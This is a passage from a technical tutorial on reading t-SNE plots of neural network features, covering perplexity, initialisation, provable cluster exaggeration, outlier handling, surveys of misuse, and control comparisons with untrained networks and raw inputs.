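The t-SNE loss penalises separating neighbours more than placing dissimilar points close together. A pair with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the sum, while a pair with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1 contributes −0.02. The second pair is penalised only indirectly, because the *q* values must add up to 1 and its large *q* leaves less for the other pairs.

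The software reduces *C* by gradient descent, which moves every dot a small step at a time in the direction opposite to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j w_{ij}\,(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_i-y_j) .$$

Each step pulls two dots together if *p* is larger than *q* for that pair and pushes them apart if *p* is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton took 1,000 such steps, starting with the dots placed randomly in a tiny area.

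For the first 50 steps they also multiplied every *p<sub>ij</sub>* by 4, which they call early exaggeration. This strengthens the attraction between neighbours, so clusters contract and leave room to move past one another. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, quote a later standard of 12 for 250 steps. They also ran the exaggeration phase alone on 10,000 handwritten digits, using settings they had derived themselves. This phase did essentially all the clustering, and the remaining steps only rearranged the result.

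None of these formulas contains a label, so shuffling the labels would recolour the dots without moving them. Some supervised variants of t-SNE do use class labels to position points, as de Bodt and colleagues note, so plots made with those variants are not evidence that the features group by label. A label column accidentally left in the data table could also produce class clusters. De Bodt and colleagues warn that sample numbers left in the table can produce oddly elongated shapes.

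### Preparing the feature vectors

Researchers have long worried about misuse of t-SNE plots in computer vision. Van der Maaten gave a tutorial talk at CVPR 2018 titled "Dos and Don'ts of using t-SNE to Understand Vision Models". A broader and more recent review by de Bodt and colleagues recommends adjusting settings that bring out different aspects of the data, such as perplexity, and usually leaving technical optimisation settings at their defaults.

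Most t-SNE implementations use straight-line distance. If the plot will accompany a cosine similarity matrix, the feature vectors should have length one, as de Bodt and colleagues ensured for their text data. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine gives the same order. Any centring should also be the same for the plot and the matrix, because centring the vectors before scaling them to length one changes the distances.

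**Number of points.** The original algorithm compares every pair of points, and van der Maaten and Hinton considered it impractical for many more than 10,000. Current software handles tens of millions. A few thousand, with equal numbers per class, are usually enough for a figure about class structure. If there are too many, the dots merge into solid patches and the last class drawn covers the others. If there are too few, the perplexity may exceed the number of inputs in a class, which forces some of each input's affinity onto other classes, and a small class can disappear into its neighbours.

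**Reduction with PCA.** Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which saved time and removed some noise. De Bodt and colleagues caution that this step can affect the plot, especially if it discards a large share of the variance. Thirty components should lose little from a ten-class network close to neural collapse, because its class means span only nine dimensions. The means of 100 equally spaced classes span 99 dimensions, so thirty components can keep at most about 30% of the variance between classes. If classes overlap because PCA kept too few components, repeating the plot with more can separate them. A layer of a few hundred neurons may not need the reduction.

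### Perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest a perplexity between 5 and 50 and used 40 themselves. The openTSNE package, which de Bodt and colleagues used, defaults to 30. The company Two Six Technologies compared settings across data sets and found that the best perplexity was most likely to be between 2 and 16. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue for a perplexity roughly equal to the expected cluster size, which would be 200 for a plot with 200 images per class.

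The idealised similarity matrix from the previous section shows why cluster size matters when choosing the perplexity. Its cosines are 0.6 within classes and 0.3 between them, which correspond to squared distances of 0.8 and 1.4, and each input has 49 others in its class. At a perplexity of 49, nearly all of an input's affinity goes to those 49. At 100, 14% goes to other classes, and at 300 about half does. Distances between real features vary more, so smaller perplexities concentrate each input's affinity on the closest inputs in its class and may split the class into subgroups.

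No single perplexity is right for every plot, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting the range. A reasonable set is 30 for the main figure, with about 10 and a value near the class size in a supplement. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that a perplexity of 2 breaks a plot into small clumps, even when the data are random noise, and that a perplexity above the number of points can merge two clusters that are far apart.

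### Starting positions, seeds and step size

Gradient descent can settle into different arrangements depending on where the dots start. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard t-SNE implementation on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start tangled the line early on, and later steps couldn't untangle it. In a plot of network features, the same problem could split one class into two pieces.

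De Bodt and colleagues therefore favour an informative start, and openTSNE starts by default from the first two principal components. Repeated runs then start from the same positions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the arrangement is stable. A few random starts with different seeds are a better test. Wattenberg and colleagues found that stability can also depend on perplexity. Five runs on a knotted loop gave several different shapes at a perplexity of 2 and practically identical ones at 50.

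The number and size of the steps rarely need changing, but bad values distort the plot in recognisable ways. Wattenberg and colleagues attribute pinched shapes to stopping too early. The learning rate scales each step. According to *t-Distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (t-SNE) Visualization*, from the documentation of the image-classification toolkit MMPretrain, the plot can look like an evenly filled ball if the rate is too high, or a dense cloud with a few outliers if it is too low. The right step size also grows with the number of points. Linderman and Steinerberger calculate that an exaggeration of 12 with a step size of 200 works well up to roughly 20,000 points, beyond which clusters contract more slowly.

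### Comparing layers or networks

Feature vectors from different layers need separate t-SNE runs. If two layers have different widths, the distance between their vectors isn't defined. Even if the widths match, the seventh neuron of one layer has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of the other. The same applies to two networks, or to a trained network and its untrained copy. A joint run would probably put each network's points in a separate group, even if both networks had organised the classes equally well.

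Separate runs should use the same inputs and settings. The orientation of each plot is arbitrary, so a class may appear at the top left in one and the bottom right in another. De Bodt and colleagues flipped some of their plots to make them easier to compare, which is harmless because flipping doesn't change the distances between points. Starting one run from the finished map of another also keeps classes in similar places, but it can carry over an arrangement that the new features don't support.

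Running t-SNE on training and held-out images together works better than running it on each set separately when their feature vectors come from the same layer, because the vectors then share a space. Readers can see whether held-out cats land among the training cats, which two separate plots can't show.

### Drawing the plot

De Bodt and colleagues recommend equal scales on both axes, since stretching the plot distorts distances. They also recommend removing tick marks and axis labels, which suggest measurements that the plot doesn't support. Small, semi-transparent dots drawn in random order keep one class from hiding another. It also helps to colour a second copy by another variable, such as the camera or hospital that produced each image. If those colours separate as cleanly as the classes do, that variable may also explain the clusters.

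As with the similarity matrix, the settings belong in the caption. A caption for an imaginary classifier might read: "The plot shows 2,000 held-out images, 200 from each of 10 classes. The features come from the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer, centred and scaled to length one, with no PCA reduction. We used openTSNE 1.0.2 with perplexity 30 and PCA initialisation. Perplexities of 10 and 200 and five random starts gave the same class clusters."

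### When clusters are guaranteed to appear

If the feature vectors form sufficiently separate clusters, t-SNE provably shows them. Linderman and Steinerberger proved the first part of this, that each cluster shrinks rapidly into a small ball during the exaggeration phase. The dots must start close together, and the exaggeration and step size must suit the number of points. Every pair of points in a cluster must also have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if each point divided its affinity evenly among the cluster. The ball is smaller when the cluster's members have less affinity for points outside it. The proof doesn't rule out two balls overlapping, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider it extremely unlikely that two clusters converge to the same centre from a random start.

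Arora and colleagues proved that the clusters also stay apart, under stricter conditions:

- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.
- Distances within a cluster are similar. No two members are much closer together than is typical for the cluster, and each member has just over half of the others within the typical distance.
- Points in different clusters are farther apart than the typical distance within either cluster, by a margin that grows slowly with the number of points.

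With suitable settings, at least 99% of random starts then produce a plot in which every dot is at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own.

Clusters that look separate in a t-SNE plot may still overlap considerably in the original space. Round Gaussian clusters in *d* dimensions have a radius of about *d*<sup>1/2</sup>, but their centres need to be only on the order of *d*<sup>1/4</sup> apart, up to logarithmic factors, for t-SNE to separate them. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with ten clusters whose centres are half a radius apart. The clusters merge in a plot of the first two principal components but separate under t-SNE. t-SNE can also reveal a tight cluster inside a more diffuse one with the same centre.

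The idealised matrix satisfies the theorem's distance conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary t-SNE plot of it. The exaggeration factor must be far larger than *k*²√*n* log *n* for *k* clusters and *n* points, and far smaller than *n*. With ten clusters, *k*²√*n* log *n* is smaller than *n* only when there are more than about two million points, and even then the usual factor of 12 is much too small. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why t-SNE works on clustered data than as a guarantee that a particular plot is accurate. It also doesn't involve labels, so a class that forms two clusters would appear as two, and it doesn't rule out false clusters when the original data have none.

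UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, also places neighbours close together, but its stronger attraction tends to produce more compact clusters with clearer gaps. On the four data sets that de Bodt and colleagues tested, UMAP preserved 8% to 25% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 20% to 46% for t-SNE. The guarantees above don't cover UMAP, and Verma reports in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* that there are no theoretical results on it.

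## What can be read off a t-SNE plot of features

Separate class clusters in a t-SNE plot are evidence that inputs tend to be closer to their own class than to other classes, but poor evidence of how much closer. *T-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any clustered plot could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

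The proof rests on a cancellation. Take again the point with three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, which had affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 at a bandwidth of 1. Now add 10 to every squared distance, which makes them 11, 14 and 19. The exponentials in the affinity formula become 0.00409, 0.00091 and 0.00007. Each is 148 times smaller than before, and so is their sum, so the affinities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. For any constant *C*,

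$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

The perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the search for the bandwidth stops at the same value too. After this step, t-SNE doesn't use the feature vectors, except perhaps to choose starting positions. Every arrangement of dots therefore has the same loss as before, and gradient descent can stop at the same arrangements. Bergam and colleagues count these arrangements as the solutions of t-SNE.

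The distances themselves have changed a lot. The farthest neighbour was three times as far away as the nearest, and now it is 1.3 times as far. If the constant were 1,000, it would be only 0.4% farther away than the nearest.

Multiplying all distances by the same factor doesn't change the solutions either, because the bandwidths scale with them. One can therefore shrink a data set and add a constant to every squared distance, making the points as close to equally far apart as one likes, without changing the solutions. For example, the idealised matrix with cosines of 0.6 within classes and 0.3 between them has the same t-SNE solutions as one with cosines of 0.301 and 0.300.

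Bergam and colleagues state the result in terms of the silhouette score. For any data set divided into clusters of at least two points, and any fraction above zero, there is an "impostor" data set that has the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but only that fraction of the original's silhouette score. In the extreme case, two clusters of equal size each shrink to a single spot in the plot, which gives the plot a perfect silhouette score of 1, while the data behind it can have any score between 0 and 1.

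The impostors keep some structure because the order of the distances is unchanged, so each point has the same nearest neighbour, second nearest and so on. If all distances were exactly equal, every affinity would be equal too, and t-SNE would have no information to form clusters from.

The same argument shows that nearly identical data can produce very different plots. Any two data sets with the same number of points can be shrunk and shifted until the points in each are almost equidistant. The two sets are then almost identical, yet each keeps its own t-SNE solutions. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% and got strikingly different plots depending on the changes. In practice, many high-dimensional data sets have nearly equal distances between points, so small differences in distance can determine the whole plot.

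They also built an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They scaled the squared distances between cells down to a small maximum, added 1 to each, and computed points with the resulting distances. The two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart, but the clusters had almost completely faded from the impostor's distance matrix.

### The same data in a Gram matrix

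A Gram matrix of the features also shows the difference. Suppose 400 inputs fall into two classes of 200, and their feature vectors have length one, with a cosine of 0.8 within a class and 0.2 between the classes. We then add a new dimension for each vector, in which that vector has the value 3 and all the others have 0.

The inner product of two different vectors is still 0.8 or 0.2, because each vector is zero on the other's private axis. But each squared length rises from 1 to 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosines drop to 0.08 and 0.02. Every squared distance increases by the same amount, 9 + 9 = 18, which does not affect t-SNE.

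| | Original vectors | With private axes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a class | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Cosine between classes | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Squared distance within a class | 0.4 | 18.4 |
| Squared distance between classes | 1.6 | 19.6 |
| Silhouette score, straight-line distance | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Share of variance between the classes | 60% | 3% |
| t-SNE affinities | Same | Same |

On a colour scale from −1 to 1, the contrast between the squares and their background falls from 30% of the range to 3%. Centring doesn't restore the contrast, since the centred cosines are about 0.60 and −0.60 for the original vectors but 0.03 and −0.03 for the extended ones. Scaling the extended vectors back to length one doesn't help either, because they all have the same length, so every distance shrinks by the same factor.

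The two t-SNE plots would be identical if both runs started from the same positions. Starting positions from PCA would differ slightly in their proportions, which could lead the runs to different solutions.

A layer of 512 neurons can't give each of 2,000 inputs its own axis. However, noise that differs from input to input has a similar effect, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances between points became more alike, but the t-SNE plots still showed two clear clusters.

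Whether this is a fault depends on the claim the plot is used to support. The private axes contain no information about the class, so a classifier could ignore them and still be right every time. t-SNE ignores them too and finds the groups correctly, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance may help to filter out noise. The plot is therefore reasonable evidence that the features group by label in some way. It can't support the claim that the class accounts for most of what the features encode, because that is true of the original vectors (the class explains 60% of the variance) but false of the extended ones (3%).

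Running PCA on the features before t-SNE makes the invariance only approximate, because PCA discards some of the directions that contain the individual noise. In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar t-SNE plots after PCA.

Scores of class structure should therefore use the feature vectors, not the coordinates of the dots. The silhouette score can be 0.8 when computed from a t-SNE plot even if it is near zero for the features. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further computation on two-dimensional coordinates, including clustering and classification, because the results would reflect the plot's distortions.

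### One added point

Adding a single point can remove the clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. In a plot of the first two principal components, the added point appeared in the middle and left the rest of the plot unchanged.

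In the private-axis example, the average of the 400 extended vectors is close to zero on every private axis, so its squared distance from each input is only 9.5, compared with 18.4 between members of the same class. When the average is added as a point, it therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of every input. At a perplexity of 30, all of each input's affinity went to its own class before the point was added, but afterwards about 54% goes to the added point and 14% to the other class.

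The original vectors do not have this problem. Their average is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each input, slightly farther than the 0.4 between members of the same class, so it receives almost no affinity. In general, the average squared distance to the mean is half the average squared distance between pairs. An added mean can therefore receive most of the affinity only if members of a class are not much closer together than inputs in general. A simple check on a feature plot is to add the mean feature vector and run t-SNE again. If the clusters dissolve, the differences between classes are probably small compared with the differences between individual inputs.

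Low perplexity makes the problem worse, because at a perplexity of 1, each point gives all its affinity to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues constructed one data set with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42, and proved that the two have identical t-SNE solutions after one point is added.

They ran a related test on features from a trained network. RoBERTa, a language model, produced a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics (business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology). They then added 220 points, making each one by averaging the vectors of ten random articles together with the centre of one of two large clusters found by k-means. The added points cut the plot's silhouette score for the original articles roughly in half, although the original vectors had not changed.

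Each cell of an uncentred similarity matrix depends on only two inputs, so adding the 220 blends would give the matrix extra rows and columns without changing the existing cells, whereas every position in a t-SNE plot depends on the whole sample. Blank, blurred or very generic images in an ordinary test sample could have feature vectors near the average and affect the plot in a similar way. One can look for them by counting how often each input appears among the nearest neighbours of others. If a few inputs are near neighbours of hundreds of others, it is worth repeating the plot without them.

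### How far away an outlier can appear

Inputs with very unusual features cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by taking the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from the other points and dividing it by the diameter of those points or by 1, whichever is larger. They proved that in a t-SNE solution with many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however far away the outlier is in the original data.

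The limit exists because t-SNE averages affinities, which gives an outlier a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*) with all other points, no matter how far away it is. On the page, the total depends on distance. If an outlier's dot were ten diameters away from a large group of dots, its total affinity on the page would be at most about 1/(100*n*), a fiftieth of that minimum, and the gradient would pull the dot back towards the others.

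The theorem alone is not a strong objection to t-SNE, since a dot three diameters away from everything else would be hard to miss. The experiments are more worrying, because the ratio was rarely above 0.2 in the plots that Bergam and colleagues made, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, the frauds mostly stood out in a plot of principal components, but t-SNE mixed them with ordinary transactions. When 1,100 distant outliers were added to the news articles, t-SNE absorbed the outliers without noticeably disturbing the topic clusters.

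Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the tasks that suit t-SNE, based on a user study in which people found outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with principal components. Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for outlier detection.

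The two groups seem to have different tasks in mind. Jeon and colleagues describe analysts who decide whether a point belongs to a cluster, often to check the quality of class labels. A t-SNE plot is useful for this because a mislabelled image tends to appear as a dot of one colour inside a cluster of another. Bergam and colleagues are concerned with points far from everything else, such as a corrupted image or one from an unrelated data set. It is safer to find these by using the feature vectors, rather than the plot, to compute each input's distance to its nearest neighbours.

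### Neighbours that a flat plot cannot keep

Some distortions are unavoidable with any plotting method. Suppose a flat plot must place neighbours closer than some distance *r* and all other pairs at least *r* apart. A dot can then have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. If there were six, at least two would lie within an angle of 60 degrees as seen from the central dot, so they would be closer than *r* to each other. In the original data, an input near the average, like the added point above, can easily have hundreds of such neighbours.

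Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study how common such obstacles are. They represent a data set as a network of links between neighbouring points, and ask how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked points closer than *r* and unlinked points at least α*r* apart. When α is below 1, some unlinked points may be closer together than some linked ones. For almost all patterns of links among *n* points, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to log *n*, even when α is small. It grows nearly as fast when every point has the same small number of links.

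The general bound is weak for plots of ordinary size. With 2,000 points and α = 1, it requires only about 1.5 dimensions, and a flat page has two. Snoeck and colleagues cite an older theorem that gives a far stronger bound for maps with straight-line distances. For the same number of points and the same α, it implies that almost all patterns require at least 134 dimensions.

But "almost all patterns" includes many that no trained network would produce. If every input were linked to all members of its class and to nothing else, one dimension would be enough, because each class could be placed at its own point on a line. Features close to neural collapse resemble this case. Snoeck and colleagues also examined random patterns with built-in clusters and found that the required dimension still typically grows with log *n*, even if the clusters are prominent. The number of clusters matters more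 than the number of points only when the clusters are extremely prominent, and even extreme prominence doesn't help if α is above 1.

A t-SNE plot of features can preserve the division into classes while losing many of the neighbour relations within them. This fits the measurements by de Bodt and colleagues, in which t-SNE kept fewer than half of each point's nearest neighbours. If an argument depends on two particular images being neighbours, one should check the distance between their feature vectors.

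### Clusters that t-SNE misses

A t-SNE plot without clusters is not good evidence that the features lack class structure. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five data sets whose clusters t-SNE failed to show, ranging from 58,000 sensor readings with nine numbers each to 11 million simulated particle collisions. For each data set, a matrix of neighbour affinities had clear blocks along the diagonal once its rows were sorted by cluster, but the t-SNE plot looked like a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a tangle.

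Yang and colleagues tried to repair the plots for the three smallest data sets. They ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default, and varied the perplexity from 10 to 150. They also changed the shape of the curve that t-SNE uses on the page, and tried two other optimisation algorithms, which usually reached a lower loss but produced no better plots. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, but its arrangements had a higher t-SNE loss than the failed plots. A more thorough search for the minimum therefore can't fix the problem in these cases.

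These failures may be less likely in a typical feature plot. None of the five data sets consists of network features, and all are much larger than the few thousand inputs in most such figures. With 58,000 points in seven classes, a perplexity of 30 links each point to a tiny part of its class, and a large class can break into fragments. Yang and colleagues say that much larger perplexities instead merge everything into one clump. In a plot with 200 inputs per class, a perplexity of 30 covers a much larger share of each class.

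The matrices contain the affinities that t-SNE takes as input, rather than the inner products of a Gram matrix, and most of their entries are zero. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the input contained the information about the clusters, and t-SNE lost it only when it positioned the points.

Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora and colleagues, proved that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters when the data meet certain conditions, but real data rarely do. Yang and colleagues checked Linderman and Steinerberger's condition on a standard collection of handwritten digits and found that 48% of the pairs within a cluster violated it. Even the MNIST sample that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an illustration did not satisfy it. None of the seven data sets that Yang and colleagues tested had the separation that Arora and colleagues require. A t-SNE plot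 can still separate clusters well when the data violate these conditions, as it usually does with handwritten digits, but its accuracy then has to be checked in some other way.

### What researchers use the plots for

Many published t-SNE plots are used to answer questions that t-SNE is not suited to. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They sorted the purposes of the plots into seven tasks and used earlier experiments to judge which methods suit each task. They consider t-SNE suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours, but not for judging distances between points or between clusters, the density of a cluster, or how well classes separate.

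People usually colour a feature plot by class to see how well the classes separate. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE shows fairly well how much classes mix, but it exaggerates the distance between classes that do not mix. If cats and dogs overlap in a plot while ships stay apart, that pattern is therefore somewhat informative, but the width of the gap around the ships has no reliable meaning.

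The review covers visual analytics papers, so it is limited evidence about neural network research. It also judges methods without considering settings such as perplexity, because hardly any of the studies reported them. Two coders classified the papers, and their agreement was only moderate before they discussed their differences. Still, people who design visualisations for a living ought to be better informed than most, so the problem is probably at least as common elsewhere. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and also reports that misreadings are common. It found that scientists use the same kind of plot both to confirm existing beliefs about their data and to look for new hypotheses.

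Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots regularly. Eight said they had tuned the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive plot with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP partly because they feared reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common these habits are. But if an author picks the perplexity that separates the classes best, the separation in the figure partly reflects that choice.

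Jeon and colleagues recommend principal components or multidimensional scaling for judging class separability, because both preserve distances better than t-SNE. But for a classifier's features with ten equally spaced classes, the first two principal components can hold only two ninths (22%) of the variance between the class means. Some classes would overlap in the plot even if they were perfectly separated in the layer. Multidimensional scaling also does badly when most distances are similar. De Bodt and colleagues found that both methods produced blurry pictures with little useful structure for a collection of encyclopedia paragraphs. A class-sorted similarity matrix avoids the problem because it doesn't reduce the features to two dimensions.

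### The case for plotting anyway

De Bodt and colleagues defend two-dimensional plots as tools for exploration, comparing them to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In their own research, such plots showed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and continuous variation between cells. Plots can also reveal wrong labels, duplicated samples and differences between batches of measurements. They let readers notice something odd in a published data set that few of them would download.

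They also think that critics single these plots out unfairly. Clustering algorithms require subjective choices too, and they reduce each input to a group number, which is arguably a larger distortion. One of them is a creator of UMAP, so they are not neutral, but they do write that a two- or three-dimensional plot "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data".

This defence works well when the plot shows something that the labels did not predict. For example, Rauber and colleagues discovered in a t-SNE plot that each house-number class splits into dark and light digits. A similarity matrix with its rows in random order within each class would have shown this split as speckle at most. The invariance that exaggerates weak clusters helps here because it makes small but consistent differences visible, such as those between two groups of images that share a label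 and have almost the same features.

The defence is much weaker when a paper uses a plot coloured by class to support the claim that "the network separates the classes". The author had this hypothesis before drawing the plot, so the plot serves as confirmation, and it may have been tuned. Viewers are also easy to persuade, because they tend to see clusters even in random patterns and to prefer plots in which the classes separate clearly. A score computed from the feature vectors is better evidence for this claim, and the plot can then illustrate the result.

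Authors who rely on a plot can report how faithful it is. De Bodt and colleagues suggest stating the share of nearest neighbours that it preserves. For a plot of classes, it also helps to give the average distances within and between classes in the original features. For the vectors with private axes, these averages are 4.29 and 4.43, so the wide gap in the plot represents a difference of 3%.

### The two pictures compared

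The similarity matrix and the t-SNE plot show different information, so neither can replace the other. The table assumes a cosine matrix sorted by label, with inputs in random order within each class.

| What a reader wants to know | Similarity matrix | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|
| How much more alike are inputs of the same class? | Shown by the contrast between the squares and the background | Not shown; cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 can give the same plot as 0.08 and 0.02 |
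| Which pairs of classes are most alike? | Shown by the brightness between their squares | Overlap is informative; distances between separate clusters are not |
| How tight is each class? | Shown by the brightness of its square | Not shown, because the bandwidth adapts to the density around each point |
| Does a class contain unexpected subgroups? | Easy to miss; at best the square looks speckled | Often shown as separate clusters |
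| Which inputs lie among another class? | Hard to find among thousands of rows | Often shown as dots of the wrong colour |
| Do the features group by something other than the label? | Shown only after sorting the rows by the other variable | Often visible before anyone has named the variable; recolouring the dots helps to identify it |
| Is an input unlike all the others? | Shown as a dark row and column if its direction is unusual; hidden if only its length is | Often hidden, because t-SNE draws distant points towards the rest |
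| Do the other inputs in the sample affect the result? | Not without centring, and usually little with it | Yes; one added point can remove the clusters |

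## Checking against raw inputs, untrained networks, random labels and new data

A clear block pattern with a good score is evidence that feature vectors group by label. Finding out whether training produced the grouping, or whether it extends to other inputs, takes a second measurement under changed conditions. There are four useful controls:

| Control | Procedure | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
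| Raw inputs | Compute the same picture and score from the pixels, sound or text | The network added something to the inputs |
| The network before training | Repeat the measurement on an untrained copy or, after fine-tuning, on the pretrained network | Training produced the grouping |
| Random labels | Train a fresh copy on shuffled labels and sort its features by them | The grouping depends on real similarities between inputs of a class |
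| Held-out data | Pass new inputs through the trained network | The grouping extends beyond the training data |

Everything else should stay the same, including the layer, the centring, the number of inputs per class and the score.

### Before and after training

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives a small example of the untrained control. A convolutional network was trained to tell cats from automobiles on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs of each, and it classified 86.5% of test images correctly. Birchfield made two t-SNE plots of test images from the 16 numbers that feed the final classifier, one with trained weights and one with untrained weights. The share of points whose nearest neighbour had the same label was 78% with trained features and about 62% with untrained features.

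Two classes of equal size would give about 50% by chance. The untrained features beat that by 12 percentage points and the trained features by 28, so the untrained features may well have contained some class structure that was too faint to see in their plot, which the book describes as having no visible structure.

The example lacks a raw-pixel baseline and includes only one network of each kind. The score comes from the dots in the plot, so t-SNE's distortions affect both numbers. Birchfield writes in the preface that an AI model produced the book from course notes that were also AI-written, so the result is better used as an illustration than as evidence about networks in general.

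Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) made larger comparisons in *Look, Listen and Learn*. They trained a network on unlabelled videos to judge whether a video frame and a one-second sound clip belong together. They then kept its weights fixed and trained linear classifiers on its features for three labelled datasets. They did the same with an untrained copy of the network.

| Test | Score | Chance | Untrained | Trained | Share already there |
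|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and automobiles | Neighbours in the plot | 50% | 62% | 78% | 43% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes of photograph | Linear classifier | 0.1% | 12.9% | 32.3% | 40% |
| ESC-50, 50 classes of sound | Linear classifier | 2% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 78% |
| DCASE, 10 classes of sound scene | Linear classifier | 10% | 85% | 93% | 90% |

The last column divides the untrained network's lead over chance by the trained network's lead. This ratio is only a rough guide, because training may replace the original structure instead of adding to it, but it differs greatly between rows. On DCASE, a set of recordings from places such as buses and parks, the untrained features beat four of the five earlier systems in the comparison. A figure showing only the trained features would have made training look far more important than it was.

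### Choosing the baseline

Either raw inputs or untrained features can show more class structure, so both are worth computing. On handwritten digits, Rauber and colleagues found more neighbour agreement in the pixels than in an untrained hidden layer. On ImageNet, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, found that a linear classifier reached 10.3% accuracy on 4,096 untrained features but only 3.4% on the roughly 150,000 pixel values of each image.

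Amid and colleagues took those random features from 4,096 copies of ResNet-18, each with its own random weights. They used one number from each copy because the outputs of a single random network are correlated. The result is good evidence that an architecture can make classes easier to separate before any training. But it isn't a baseline for a particular layer, because that requires the layer's own activations in an untrained copy of the network.

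The untrained copy should have the same architecture as the trained network and draw its weights from the same initial distribution. In the ImageNet comparison by Arandjelović and Zisserman, their own untrained network reached 12.9%, while another architecture with random weights reached 18.3%. On CIFAR-10, Amid and colleagues got better random features from a small convolutional network than from much deeper ones. ResNet-18's random features became clearly worse when the weights weren't drawn from that network's usual distribution. Repeating the measurement with about five sets of random weights shows how much the baseline varies.

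A plot meant to show random features can accidentally include the effect of training. Amid and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 10,240 features from random networks, using the labels of CIFAR-10 images, and plotted its output probabilities for the same images in two dimensions. The classes form clusters much like those of a trained network. The plot supports the claim that the classes can be partly recovered from random features, but doesn't show that random features form those clusters on their own.

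Untrained features can group images by class because they preserve simple properties such as colour and brightness. In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2023) used trained and untrained networks to find the real photographs nearest to a computer-generated face. One trained network returned adults wearing caps, and another returned men in front of green foliage. Two untrained networks returned faces with similar colours and brightness but very different ages and backgrounds.

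Lee and colleagues also changed a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the set's features moved. For a trained network, replacing 75% of the images with images from other datasets moved the features about three times as far as altering the colours, brightness and contrast. For an untrained copy, the colour changes moved them about 24 times as far as the replacement. The colour changes also moved the features most in three other untrained architectures.

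An untrained network can produce a block pattern if ships tend to be blue and frogs green. One can test this by converting the images to greyscale and equalising their brightness. If the untrained network's blocks fade and the trained network's remain, colour and brightness probably account for much of the untrained baseline.

If the trained network scores clearly higher than the untrained copies, one can claim that training strengthened the grouping and report by how much. If the scores are about equal, the figure supports only a claim about the inputs or the architecture. If the trained network scores higher than its untrained copy but not higher than the raw inputs, training may only have restored structure that the random layers had blurred, so the figure is not evidence that the network improved on the pixels.

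### How input similarity distorts comparisons

Researchers also compare the similarity matrices of two networks, for example to argue that both have learned the same organisation. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is the centred alignment described earlier with the second network's matrix in place of the label matrix. Two networks with identical matrices score 1.

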